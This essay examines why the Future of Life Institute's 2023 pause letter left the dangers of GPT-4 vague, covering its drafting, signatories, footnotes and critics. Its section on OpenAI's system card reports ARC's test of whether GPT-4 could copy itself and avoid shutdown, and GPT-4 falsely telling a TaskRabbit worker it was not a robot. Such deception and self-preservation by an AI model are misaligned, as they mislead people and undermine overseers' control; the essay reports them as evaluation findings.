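# Why the 2023 AI pause letter did not spell out the dangers of GPT-4, and how vague warnings affect debate and policy

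## What the letter said about danger, and what it left out

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the "pause letter"), an open letter asking AI companies to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is about 600 words long without its footnotes. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the businessman Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. In the letter, FLI raised dangers as large as machines replacing humanity, but did not explain how GPT-4 or its successors would bring them about.

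### GPT-4, FLI and the letter's two dates

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. This learning, called training, is long and costly, and it happens before the company releases the model. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, according to *GPT-4 Release*, a briefing by MoFo, a law firm that has OpenAI as a client. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, up from the bottom tenth for the previous model.

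FLI was founded in 2014, and Musk gave it $10 million the following year (Vice, *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*). *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) quotes its mission as steering technology "away from extreme, large-scale risks". FLI's main worry about AI is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

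The letter is dated 22 March, but it became public about a week later. Vice reported that it was published on a Tuesday, which was 28 March, and Stein-Perlman's repost on a discussion forum, *FLI open letter* (2023), is time-stamped early on 29 March. FLI had been gathering signatures privately and had given the press an embargoed copy. FLI admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone shared that copy on social media too soon.

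Counts of the letter's signatures vary. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 31,810 on the letter's page, while *Why They're Worried*, a survey of early signatories by Struckman and Kupiec (2023), reported over 50,000 in less than two months. Both figures are probably right but count different things. In the first days, pranksters added the names of people who had never signed, including Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. FLI then announced, in a notice reproduced in Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that it was still collecting signatures but had stopped displaying new ones until its checks caught up.

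Other numbers from that spring fit this explanation. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported over 30,000 signers on 31 March. Around the same time, the Guardian found only about 1,800 names on the letter, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. An FLI copy of 5 May lists 27,565. This drop over five weeks makes little sense unless the earlier total included names that FLI had not yet checked. So 50,000 is most likely the number of submissions and 31,810 the number that FLI accepted, though Struckman and Kupiec do not say where they got their figures. Writing for FLI a year later, Aguirre (2024) used the lower of the two in *The Pause Letter*.

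### Four things a warning can specify

A warning can be divided into four parts, and it can be exact about some and vague about others. The harm is what goes wrong, the path is the steps that lead to it, the scope is which AI systems the warning covers, and the request is who should do what, and until when.

An engineer who wants a bridge closed might supply all four. She could warn that the deck might drop under a heavy lorry because salt water has corroded the bearings. She could add that the twin bridge upstream has the same fault, and that the council should keep lorries off both until the bearings are replaced. A fire alarm conveys little more than a request to leave, but it works well because everyone in the building agreed on the rest beforehand.

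Describing the path to harm does the most to make a warning checkable. Someone who doubts the engineer can inspect the bearings, and once the council has replaced them, the reason for the closure is gone. If the engineer hadn't mentioned the bearings, people would have only the engineer's word to go on.

### From the opening claim to the four questions

The letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and ...". "Profound" describes how large the harm might be, but not what it is. For support, FLI pointed to "extensive research" and admissions by the AI labs, but left the details of both to footnotes. The next sentence comes from the Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 guidelines that thousands of scientists have signed. It warns that advanced AI could mean a profound change in the history of life on Earth, which might be a good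 change.

FLI then comes closest to explaining how harm could occur, writing that labs are in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". Readers can infer that competition makes companies rush out systems they do not understand, and that those systems then do damage. But the sentence does not establish that last step, since an unpredictable system may be dangerous or merely useless.

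Even the word "predict" could have been more precise. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which FLI's letter cited, shows that some properties of the model were easier to predict than others. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next piece of text, with high accuracy. It did this by fitting a curve to the results of smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Particular abilities were harder to foresee. On one task where larger models had tended to do worse, GPT-4 reversed the trend. FLI could have warned that nobody can tell in advance which abilities the next model will have, which would have been a narrower and better supported claim.

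The letter's second paragraph begins with the claim that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and goes straight on to four questions. The most concrete is "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" That harm is easy to recognise, but FLI did not explain who would do the flooding, or why a model beyond GPT-4 would make it worse than GPT-4 already could. "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" also describes a recognisable harm, but in its most extreme form and without a date.

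The next question is broader: "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" The word "eventually" shifts the scope from contemporary systems to ones that no lab had built. The last question, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", leaves unclear who would gain control. It could be machines, but the following sentence suggests it could also be "unelected tech leaders", to whom FLI insists such decisions must not fall. FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, gave both answers that week. According to Vice, he described a worst case in which humans gradually lose control of civilization, and a current risk that control passes to a few unelected people in tech companies. A remedy for one of these harms might do nothing about the other.

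With its "Should we" questions, FLI asked readers to judge whether an outcome would be good, and hardly anyone wants every job automated or humanity replaced. A sceptic would instead dispute whether training a model beyond GPT-4 brings these outcomes any closer. The questions presuppose that it does. If FLI had written statements instead, it would have had to argue for that claim.

After the questions, FLI wrote that developers should build powerful AI only once "we are confident" that its effects will be good and its risks manageable, and that this confidence must be firmer the larger the possible effects. It then cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to have independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast the compute used for them grows. FLI responded, "That point is now," but gave no reason for the timing beyond its earlier remark about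 general tasks.

### The request, and the systems it applied to

The request is much firmer. The letter calls on all AI labs to pause immediately for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, with every key actor taking part. If the labs cannot arrange this quickly, it says governments should impose a moratorium, a temporary halt with the force of law. Struckman and Kupiec called the letter "very precise in its call", which is fair, but FLI gave no method for verifying a pause, as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*.

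Many people thought FLI had proposed a broader halt than it had. The headline of Kahn's article described a "6-month ban on creating powerful A.I.", and Asia Business Daily described a halt to AI development. FLI asked only for a pause in training new models more powerful than GPT-4. Under its proposal, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, and customers could have kept using it. FLI also wanted researchers to keep working on existing systems to make them more accurate, safe and interpretable. Some of the confusion may come from a separate campaign in the same week. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed the pause letter, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases.

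The letter's first question was about machine-written propaganda, which anyone could already try to produce with GPT-4 in March 2023. The pause would not have stopped them, because it applied only to training models more powerful than GPT-4.

The scope of the pause depended on the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", which FLI did not define. Power might mean a model's size, training compute or performance. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and compute secret, citing competition and safety, so outsiders guessed. In the LessWrong discussion thread *GPT-4*, one commenter took a figure of 25,000 chips from a bank's research note, assumed each ran at half of 300 trillion operations per second for 90 days, and arrived at roughly 3 × 10^25 operations. An error in any of those figures would have changed a threshold based on compute.

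GPT-4's test scores were public, but they did not give a single measure of how powerful it was. It reached about the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam but stayed below the 5th on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. A later model could easily score higher on one and lower on the other. Three days after the letter was published, the Future of Life Institute suggested using training compute as the measure, and governments later took up the idea.

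During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase does not specify which dangers systems should be safe from. An auditor would need to know, because testing whether a model helps propagandists is very different from testing whether it can escape its operators. The footnote to the phrase cites the OECD AI Principles, under which AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". That standard is looser because it tolerates some risk, whereas "beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal trials and concerns how sure one has to be.

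FLI closed its demands with seven governance measures for developers and policymakers to work on in parallel. Two of them address specific harms. Watermarking and provenance systems would help people tell real content from machine-made content and trace leaked models, and new institutions would help society cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy". The other five could apply to almost any danger: new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The letter sets no deadline or funding amount for any of the seven.

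### What the footnotes carried

Readers had to look in the letter's notes for how the harm might come about. The note for "extensive research" lists twelve works, which Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* describes as being by academics and by current and former staff of OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. FLI did not indicate which work supported which danger, and the works cover a range of subjects. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is about AI that far exceeds human ability at essentially everything. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is about systems that try to gain power. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues wrote on the labour market, and Laura Weidinger and colleagues on the ethical and social risks of language models. The list also includes Tegmark's own *Life 3.0*. Its first entry is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by the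 linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues.

Bender's view of the danger conflicts with much of the rest. After the letter came out, she wrote in a tweet quoted by Vice that the risks in her paper were about the concentration of power in human hands, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and to nature, and had never been about AI that is too powerful. AI systems already cause most of the harms she lists. The disagreement matters for the letter's scope, because a reader whom Bender persuades has no reason to draw a line just above GPT-4 when models at or below that level are already doing the damage. A reader who fears power-seeking systems may well want a line there or near it.

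The note on the labs' admissions cites an ABC News interview in which Altman said he was a little scared and a *Time* article in which DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, urged caution. Only one note concerns GPT-4 itself. It cites OpenAI's technical report and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues. FLI used both papers as evidence that AI systems were becoming competitive with people, not that they were dangerous. One early reader, commenting under *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, noticed that the letter contained nothing on what GPT-4 could do or why it was a concern at that moment.

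### What OpenAI had already documented

The technical report also discussed danger at length. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's published account of the model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards, follows the report's appendix and lists twelve areas of risk. OpenAI had engaged more than 50 outside experts for it, many of whom probed early versions of GPT-4 for weaknesses. FLI had therefore cited, for another purpose, a document that contained much of the detail missing from the letter.

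The testers' results suggested that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many fields, especially with a human editor, though its tendency to state falsehoods made it less useful where reliability mattered. OpenAI expected GPT-4 to affect even work that takes years of experience, such as legal services. But it referred to "the automation of certain jobs", while FLI wrote about automating all jobs.

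The pause letter does not mention weapons. The testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and found that it shortened the research, in some cases by several hours. People without scientific training stood to gain the most. OpenAI added that access to the model was not enough on its own to produce a weapon, and that many of its answers were too vague or inaccurate to use.

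The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside group that OpenAI had given early access, ran the experiment closest to "loss of control". ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. It then tested whether the model could make money, set up further copies and protect itself from being shut down. GPT-4 was ineffective at this. It did better on one of the smaller tasks, which was more worrying. It had to get a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it was not and blamed poor eyesight. OpenAI treated the overall result as preliminary because ARC did not have the final version of the model and could not train it further for the task.

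The card also discusses the race between companies, more explicitly than FLI's letter does. OpenAI feared that competition would lower safety standards and spread bad habits, so it recruited forecasters with good track records to estimate what would slow the race. One measure they identified was delaying GPT-4's launch by another six months. FLI also asked for six months, but as a pause in training the next models, and its letter did not use the forecast.

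FLI's staff knew the GPT-4 system card. Akhil summarised it for FLI's newsletter readers on 31 March, recommended reading it in full and presented it as a reason for the pause. FLI could have used the card to explain how a later model might cause harm: GPT-4 with an editor can already rival human propagandists in many fields, and a more accurate successor would not be held back by factual errors as GPT-4 is. But that letter would have been about propaganda. The card had little about nonhuman minds replacing humanity beyond ARC's preliminary test, which GPT-4 had failed.

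## Why the letter gave no detailed account of the danger

Several people behind the pause letter have explained why they wrote or backed it, including FLI's president, Max Tegmark; its co-founder Jaan Tallinn; its executive director, Anthony Aguirre; and Yoshua Bengio, whom FLI consulted on the draft. In the interviews and posts discussed below, they talk about timing, signatures and the choice of six months, but none of them says that FLI kept the danger vague on purpose or that the missing detail was a mistake. Their aims and the speed at which they worked are documented, but any link between those facts and the vague wording is an inference.

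### Who wrote the letter, and how quickly

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) posted *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) three days after the letter became public. According to the FAQs, FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. The thousands of people who signed therefore did not negotiate the wording. If it suited many different readers, that was because a small group had guessed well or been lucky.

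In *Pausing the AI Revolution*, an April 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the early Skype engineer Tallinn remembered the idea coming up on an FLI call on 21 March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter is dated 22 March, so FLI either drafted it overnight or chose the date before the text was final. Struckman and Kupiec write that FLI approached the early signatories weeks before publication, which cannot be right if Tallinn remembers correctly.

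Tallinn, a participant speaking within a month of the events, said speed was one consideration in the drafting. He said the letter would have been much better if the group had spent several weeks on it, but they did not want to let the perfect be the enemy of the good.

Haste is still an incomplete explanation, because the drafters found time to argue over other parts of the text. They put the six-month figure into some drafts and took it out of others. Tallinn said one argument finally settled the matter: if the labs refused an indefinite pause, people could reply that six months would of course have been possible, but refusing six months would leave no such excuse. If the pause did happen, it would prove that the labs could stop. Chace, in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, reports a further argument, that China could not plausibly erase the American lead in six months. Tallinn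 wanted a longer pause, perhaps an indefinite one.

The drafters chose the length of the pause, the letter's most exact number, for tactical reasons, after thinking hard about how readers would react to it. Nothing in Tallinn's account suggests a similar debate over how to describe the danger.

### What FLI added three days later

FLI's FAQ gave three concrete examples that were missing from the letter. In the first, researchers showed in 2022 that a model meant to design medicines could instead generate new biochemical weapons. The second was the TaskRabbit episode from OpenAI's system card, and the third was a news report about the suicide of a person who had been talking to what FLI called a "GPT clone".

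These examples are much easier to check than the four questions in the letter, since each concerns a particular system and event. But they fit the request badly, because a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have affected none of them. The drug-design model was a specialised chemistry tool, FLI itself described the chatbot as an imitation, and GPT-4 was already on sale.

FLI gave the examples in reply to people who thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals the best humans at almost any task, was hype. It argued that AI could do harm whether or not AGI was close. Elsewhere in the FAQ, FLI listed present harms such as discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage, and attributed them to AI systems "of any capacity". This list answered critics who thought FLI did not care about such harms, but like Bender's, it gave no reason to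 stop just above GPT-4.

FLI also responded to the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It wrote that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not propose a number. Chace reports that Tallinn later hoped the US government would forbid models needing more than 10^25 operations. If the LessWrong estimate of about 3 × 10^25 for GPT-4 is roughly correct, that limit would have fallen below GPT-4 itself, which is stricter than anything in the letter.

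OpenAI's secrecy probably explains why the letter had no compute threshold. Akhil complained in FLI's newsletter that OpenAI had departed from the norm by giving no details about GPT-4. Without knowing how much compute OpenAI had used, FLI could only have guessed at a limit just above it. Secrecy doesn't explain why the letter left out the harms, because OpenAI had disclosed those in the system card.

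### What the drafters hoped to achieve

Six months after the letter, Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, asked Tegmark what he had been trying to accomplish. Tegmark replied that many people were anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of being called Luddite scaremongers. "My key goal with the pause letter was to legitimize this," he said, so that people would feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He had never expected an immediate pause.

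He told The Guardian (2023) much the same that week. He said many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause, but competition kept any company from pausing alone. He considered the letter a success because it had made alarm about AI "socially acceptable", and he pointed to the Senate hearings and the planned British summit that followed.

By then no pause had happened, and it is easy to say afterwards that one never expected a pause. Tallinn's interview is a useful check because he gave it in April. It supports Tegmark's account of the aim, since Tallinn said that FLI wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning that worried people know that others are worried too, and know that those others know it. But Tallinn was more hopeful about a pause than Tegmark remembers being. He thought the letter might still bring one about, and put the chances of success and failure both in double digits.

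An aim of this kind depends more on the signatures than on the argument. A long list of respected names shows people who are privately worried about AI that their worry is respectable, whether or not the letter explains how a catastrophe would unfold. A precise explanation could even give some potential signatories a reason not to sign. This is an inference from the stated aim, and neither Tegmark nor Tallinn draws it.

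Tallinn gave another reason that bears on the missing detail. He said people in the labs had already spoken publicly about the need to be careful, to coordinate and perhaps to pause, but had never said when. One purpose of the letter, he said, was to ask, "how about now?" This explains why FLI quoted OpenAI's remark about independent review "at some point" and answered that the point had come. FLI also wrote in its FAQ that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had acknowledged the risks. In FLI's view, the companies it was addressing had already conceded the danger, so it needed to argue with them only about the date. Newspaper readers who had not followed those discussions did not get this background.

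In an interview with Filan (2025), Aguirre said that FLI had taken public positions before, on autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons, but that these had been less directly opposed to what the major companies were doing. With the pause letter, FLI moved further into advocacy. This is slightly at odds with Tegmark's account, because people who want to open a conversation can give their reasons later, while those who want companies to give up something valuable usually have to give them at once.

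Aguirre did not discuss why FLI described the danger so generally. He did say that predictions from Metaculus, the forecasting site he helped to start, had been less useful to FLI than he expected, because whether an event was 70 or 80 per cent likely rarely changed anyone's decision. He found more value in the work before the forecast, when people turned a broad worry into a question precise enough that everyone agreed on what would count as an answer. The letter's question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" would not meet that standard. Since one of FLI's leaders had years of practice at making vague questions exact, the wording is unlikely to reflect a lack of skill.

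### Who signed, and why

For a course in the spring of 2023, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked early signatories why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public and to nearly all the early signatories at MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 responses, about 26 per cent. They spoke with 21 of the respondents, and the rest filled in forms. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

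Struckman and Kupiec admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". MIT is over-represented. Three-quarters of the people they wrote to did not take part, and those who did may have had more complicated feelings about the letter than those who did not. Participants also approved how the paper portrayed them, which guards against misquotation but gave them a chance to soften what they had said. The answers cannot represent the tens of thousands who signed later, but they are better evidence about the early experts, whose names gave the letter much of its credibility.

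According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority of respondents did not, in the words of one who was anonymous, "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University also signed, though he thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Another signatory had not read the whole letter.

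They signed anyway because they all thought AI development was moving too fast. Peter Reiner, who works on neuroethics, believed the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he thought that they, rather than a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that he agreed with it on average.

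Their own worries were often more specific than those in the letter. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more numerous and harder to spot. Rosman worried about fraudsters who clone a voice from a short recording and stage a fake kidnapping. Camilo Rojas, who researches wearable devices, objected to chatbots sold as "coaches" because people bond strongly with coaches. Winfield was angry about the poorly paid moderators who screen disturbing material for technology companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, feared extinction most, and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of it was reason enough not to pursue powerful AI.

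FLI could therefore have filled a letter with concrete harms that its own first signatories had described. But most of those harms had little to do with nonhuman minds replacing humanity, and many did not require a model more powerful than GPT-4.

### Did FLI leave the wording open on purpose?

Drafters who need people with different aims to support one text may leave its wording open. This is called strategic ambiguity, an idea the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg set out in a 1984 article about organisations. He argued that speakers do not always need to be clear. If a company states its goals loosely, its members can read their own priorities into them and still work together. Loose wording also lets the speaker change course later or deny having meant any particular thing.

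Some of this fits the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) described the danger loosely, and people with very different fears signed. It is harder to tell whether FLI intended this. Koppel told Struckman and Kupiec that FLI was looking for "some common ground" that would bring in as many signatories as it could, but he signed the letter and did not draft it, so this is his interpretation. In its FAQ, FLI said it was "OK" that some signatories did not fully agree, and that full consensus on all the difficult issues was probably impossible. Because FLI wrote this after some signatories had publicly hedged their support, it shows that FLI tolerated disagreement, but not that it had planned for it.

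The disagreement among people close to the draft is stronger evidence. Tallinn told the Cognitive Revolution he estimated that each frontier training run carried a 1 to 50 per cent risk of "complete annihilation of the planet". Bengio, explaining why he signed in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, thought the likely danger was what people would do with these tools, out of bad intentions or because they did not understand the consequences. He also disagreed with many things people had written about existential and long-term risks.

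If the letter had set out a single path to catastrophe, FLI would have had to choose between Tallinn's view and Bengio's, and might have lost Bengio's signature. FLI may have realised this and worded the letter to avoid the choice. Or perhaps nobody considered it, and each worry in the group simply got its own question. The text would look the same either way, and nothing Tallinn or Bengio said shows which happened.

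Eisenberg's idea of strategic ambiguity does not fully fit the signatories. Strategic ambiguity works when supporters read their own meaning into a text and so believe they agree with it. Vardi and Baeza-Yates, however, understood FLI's reasons, rejected them and signed for the publicity. The respondents shared a wish to slow AI development, and Struckman and Kupiec credit the letter's concrete proposal, not its vague warning, with bringing people together.

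FLI also lost at least one signature because the letter was vague. Murray (2023) asked computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, about the letter. One of them, Sameer Singh, shared his colleagues' concerns but had not signed, mainly because the letter did not focus enough on "concrete, real dangers and actionable plans". He worried that language models seem reliable enough for critical uses but are not. He thought FLI was focused on the wrong danger, so more detail about machines outsmarting humanity would not have persuaded him. He might have signed a letter that detailed the dangers of unreliable software, but that letter could have put off someone like Koppel. Struckman and Kupiec set out to study people who had signed, so their survey cannot show how many signatures a more specific letter would have gained or lost.

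### Brevity, citations and dangerous detail

Length may have been one reason, since open letters are usually short and 600 words cannot hold a full theory of AI risk, but none of the four men mentions it. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, explained why it kept its own statement, released two months later, to one sentence. FLI also had some room for more detail, since it included seven governance measures and a closing passage about a long "AI summer", and the drug-design example takes up only one sentence in the FAQ. Bengio was not much more specific when he spoke to reporters alongside FLI after the letter's release. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer*, an article from his research institute in Montreal, quotes him as concerned that powerful tools "can also have negative uses" for which society is not ready.

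FLI may instead have relied on the footnotes to explain the danger. The letter's appeal to "extensive research" supports this. The footnotes cite books on the subject by Tegmark, who helped organise the letter (*Life 3.0*), and Russell, one of the experts consulted on it (*Human Compatible*). They also cite work by Michael Cohen and colleagues on how advanced AI agents might interfere with the rewards meant to guide them, which is a fairly specific way that people could lose control of AI. People who have spent years with these arguments can easily forget that most readers don't know them. But a drafter relying on the footnotes would normally have matched the works to particular dangers, and FLI did not.

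FLI may also have been cautious, because a detailed description of how to cause a disaster might help someone cause it. Biologists sometimes argue about whether to publish dangerous results for the same reason. There is no evidence that this concern held FLI back, and its newsletter that week suggests it did not. In it, Akhil told 25,000 or more subscribers that a commercially available drug-discovery model could generate over 40,000 pathogens in about six hours, including the nerve agent VX. VX is a chemical, not a pathogen, and the mistake shows how easily a specific claim can go wrong. Other researchers had already made the experiment public, so FLI could have repeated the finding in the letter just as safely.

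### Uncertainty about future systems

After haste, honest uncertainty is the explanation for the missing detail with the most testimony behind it. Bengio wrote that harm from political manipulation, especially through disinformation, was "easy to predict", unlike the longer-term risk of AI systems that do harm despite their programmers' objectives. He also pointed out that the letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, a claim he called "technically wrong". Someone with that view could not honestly have signed a letter that described GPT-4 escaping control.

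FLI made similar admissions elsewhere. Akhil wrote that nobody could know with certainty how close humanity was to AGI. In its FAQ, FLI granted that it might be wrong in expecting AGI sooner than many people had thought, and said nobody knew the upper limit of AI systems' power. Russell had asked Sébastien Bubeck, lead author of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, whether GPT-4 had developed internal goals that guided its output. According to Struckman and Kupiec, Bubeck answered, "We have no idea."

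Some signatories saw this ignorance as itself the reason to pause. Padhraic Smyth, another computer scientist at Irvine, told Murray that researchers can write down the mathematics by which a model learns but lack the tools to work out what the trained model can do. His colleague Pierre Baldi gave unforeseen dangers as the main reason for a moratorium. This argument is the best defence of FLI's wording. If the labs could say exactly how the next model would go wrong, they could test for that fault and correct it, and would have less need to stop. A detailed scenario might also have led readers to think the danger was over once the labs had ruled that scenario out.

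However, uncertainty does not justify all of the letter's lack of detail. If the risk of disinformation was as easy to predict as Bengio thought, the letter could have described it instead of including only one question about propaganda.

A warning could also be both uncertain and specific. Tallinn's range of 1 to 50 per cent is very wide, but the outcome he feared is clear. Russell, whom Struckman and Kupiec also quote, noted that GPT-4 was limited in its ability to form and carry out complex plans, and that it was hard to say future releases would be limited in the same way. Had the letter included this modest, one-sentence claim, readers would have learned why the next model might be more dangerous than GPT-4, and the labs would have known which ability to test for before they trained it.

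## What critics made of the missing detail, and the replies

Critics of the pause letter disagreed about what was missing from it. Some thought FLI should have described what companies were already doing instead of warning about machines that did not exist. Others wanted a clearer argument for stopping at that moment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, thought FLI had greatly understated the danger. A longer letter could not have satisfied them all, because other critics objected most to the details Yudkowsky wanted.

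### The wrong dangers

Three days after the letter became public, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype" in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. FLI's list of supporting research began with a paper by the same four researchers. They agreed that people need ways to tell real media from synthetic media, and that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide such matters. But they thought FLI had pointed readers towards imaginary "powerful digital minds". In their view, the harm came from companies that exploited workers, took huge amounts of other people's data, spread synthetic media and gathered power in a few hands.

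They also objected to the letter's vocabulary on practical grounds, because people who hear a text generator called a mind may believe that it thinks and trust its answers too readily. These people may also blame the machine when something goes wrong, although the company that built it is responsible. Gebru and colleagues wanted laws instead of a pause. The laws would make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including artists, gig workers and the moderators traumatised by filtering what models produce.

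Some of this criticism is unfair to the letter. Gebru and colleagues wrote that it addressed none of the ongoing harms, but the Future of Life Institute had asked for liability for harm caused by AI, and for watermarking, which they praised. They were right that the letter ignored exploited workers and the taking of data. They also caught a bad mistake in the footnotes, where the institute listed eugenics among the technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused, as if its harm were only potential.

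Tegmark defended the citations to Reuters: "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." The defence fails by that standard, because the sentence was about research showing profound risks from AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence", and Gebru and colleagues considered such systems imaginary. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work FLI also cited, had a similar complaint. She had argued that AI already in use could influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that it did not need human-level intelligence to make those risks worse. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whom the letter also cited, stood by it.

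Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, gave a better answer. He called the harms that Gebru and colleagues listed legitimate and important, but objected that they had made exploitative practices "the" focus of concern rather than one of several. He compared this to cancer researchers belittling people who work on car safety. He also doubted that such harsh critics of language models could want anyone to build GPT-5, and thought they had missed a chance to oppose it. Marcus thought people could worry about both kinds of danger, while Gebru and colleagues thought concern about one was crowding out concern about the other. Neither side offered evidence, though researchers have since tested the question in experiments.

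### Real dangers, badly described

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed with FLI that misinformation, safety and the effect on jobs were three of the main risks of AI. But in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they argued that FLI had described a speculative version of each risk and left out the version that was already hurting people.

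FLI had asked about machines flooding information channels with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that writing propaganda is easier than getting people to see it. Models capable of writing it had been freely available for a while, and Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no prominent case of anyone using them that way. They worried more about ordinary users relying on a system that produces plausible text whether or not it is true. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles, and later found errors in 41 of them.

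On jobs, they thought FLI had taken OpenAI's exam results at face value, when scores on tests designed for humans are weak evidence of how useful a model is at work. They expected AI to shift power from workers to companies, as it had when the makers of image generators used artists' work without paying for it. A pause would not help those artists, but a tax on AI companies could fund the arts.

Narayanan and Kapoor focused on computer security instead of nonhuman minds and loss of control. Users had already tricked almost every chatbot into leaking confidential details. Once companies connected these models to other software, attackers could steal personal data, shut down systems or release a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. None of this required a better model than those already on sale. The two wanted companies to work on the problem with academics, and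 feared that the letter's exaggerations would lead companies to lock down their models instead.

The CNET example is more useful to a regulator than any of FLI's four questions because it shows what went wrong, how, and with which kind of tool. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to rely on product safety and consumer protection, treating each use of AI separately, since a search engine and a medical tool fail in different ways. They thought containing the technology itself would not work, because language models were far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons and a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA, in the same class as GPT-3, could already run on a 2020 laptop.

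In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the AI commentator Zvi accepted that there was almost no hope of controlling a model like LLaMA after its release. He therefore argued for intervening earlier, during training, which is slow and expensive and requires specialised equipment. The two proposals are compatible, because consumer law can deal with faults in products on sale, while a limit on training affects only the few companies able to build something stronger. Which should come first depends on whether the next model will bring a new kind of danger.

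### A reason to stop now

Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, went after the letter's logic. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing, was spending the year at OpenAI on the theory of AI safety, though he wrote only for himself. He thought extreme caution about AI was far from absurd, and said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to win him over to a pause. Before that, he wanted the signatories to answer four questions:

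1. Would their reasoning have applied to almost any new technology, such as the printing press, radio or the internet?
2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
3. How would anyone know when it was safe to resume?
4. Had they been ridiculing GPT until about a week earlier, and if so, how could it now threaten humanity's existence?

Either answer to Aaronson's last question is awkward for GPT-4's critics. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, as some people said, then he argued that a smarter GPT-5 should be safer and the labs ought to hurry. If it was dangerous because it was too smart, he thought its detractors should admit that it was smart.

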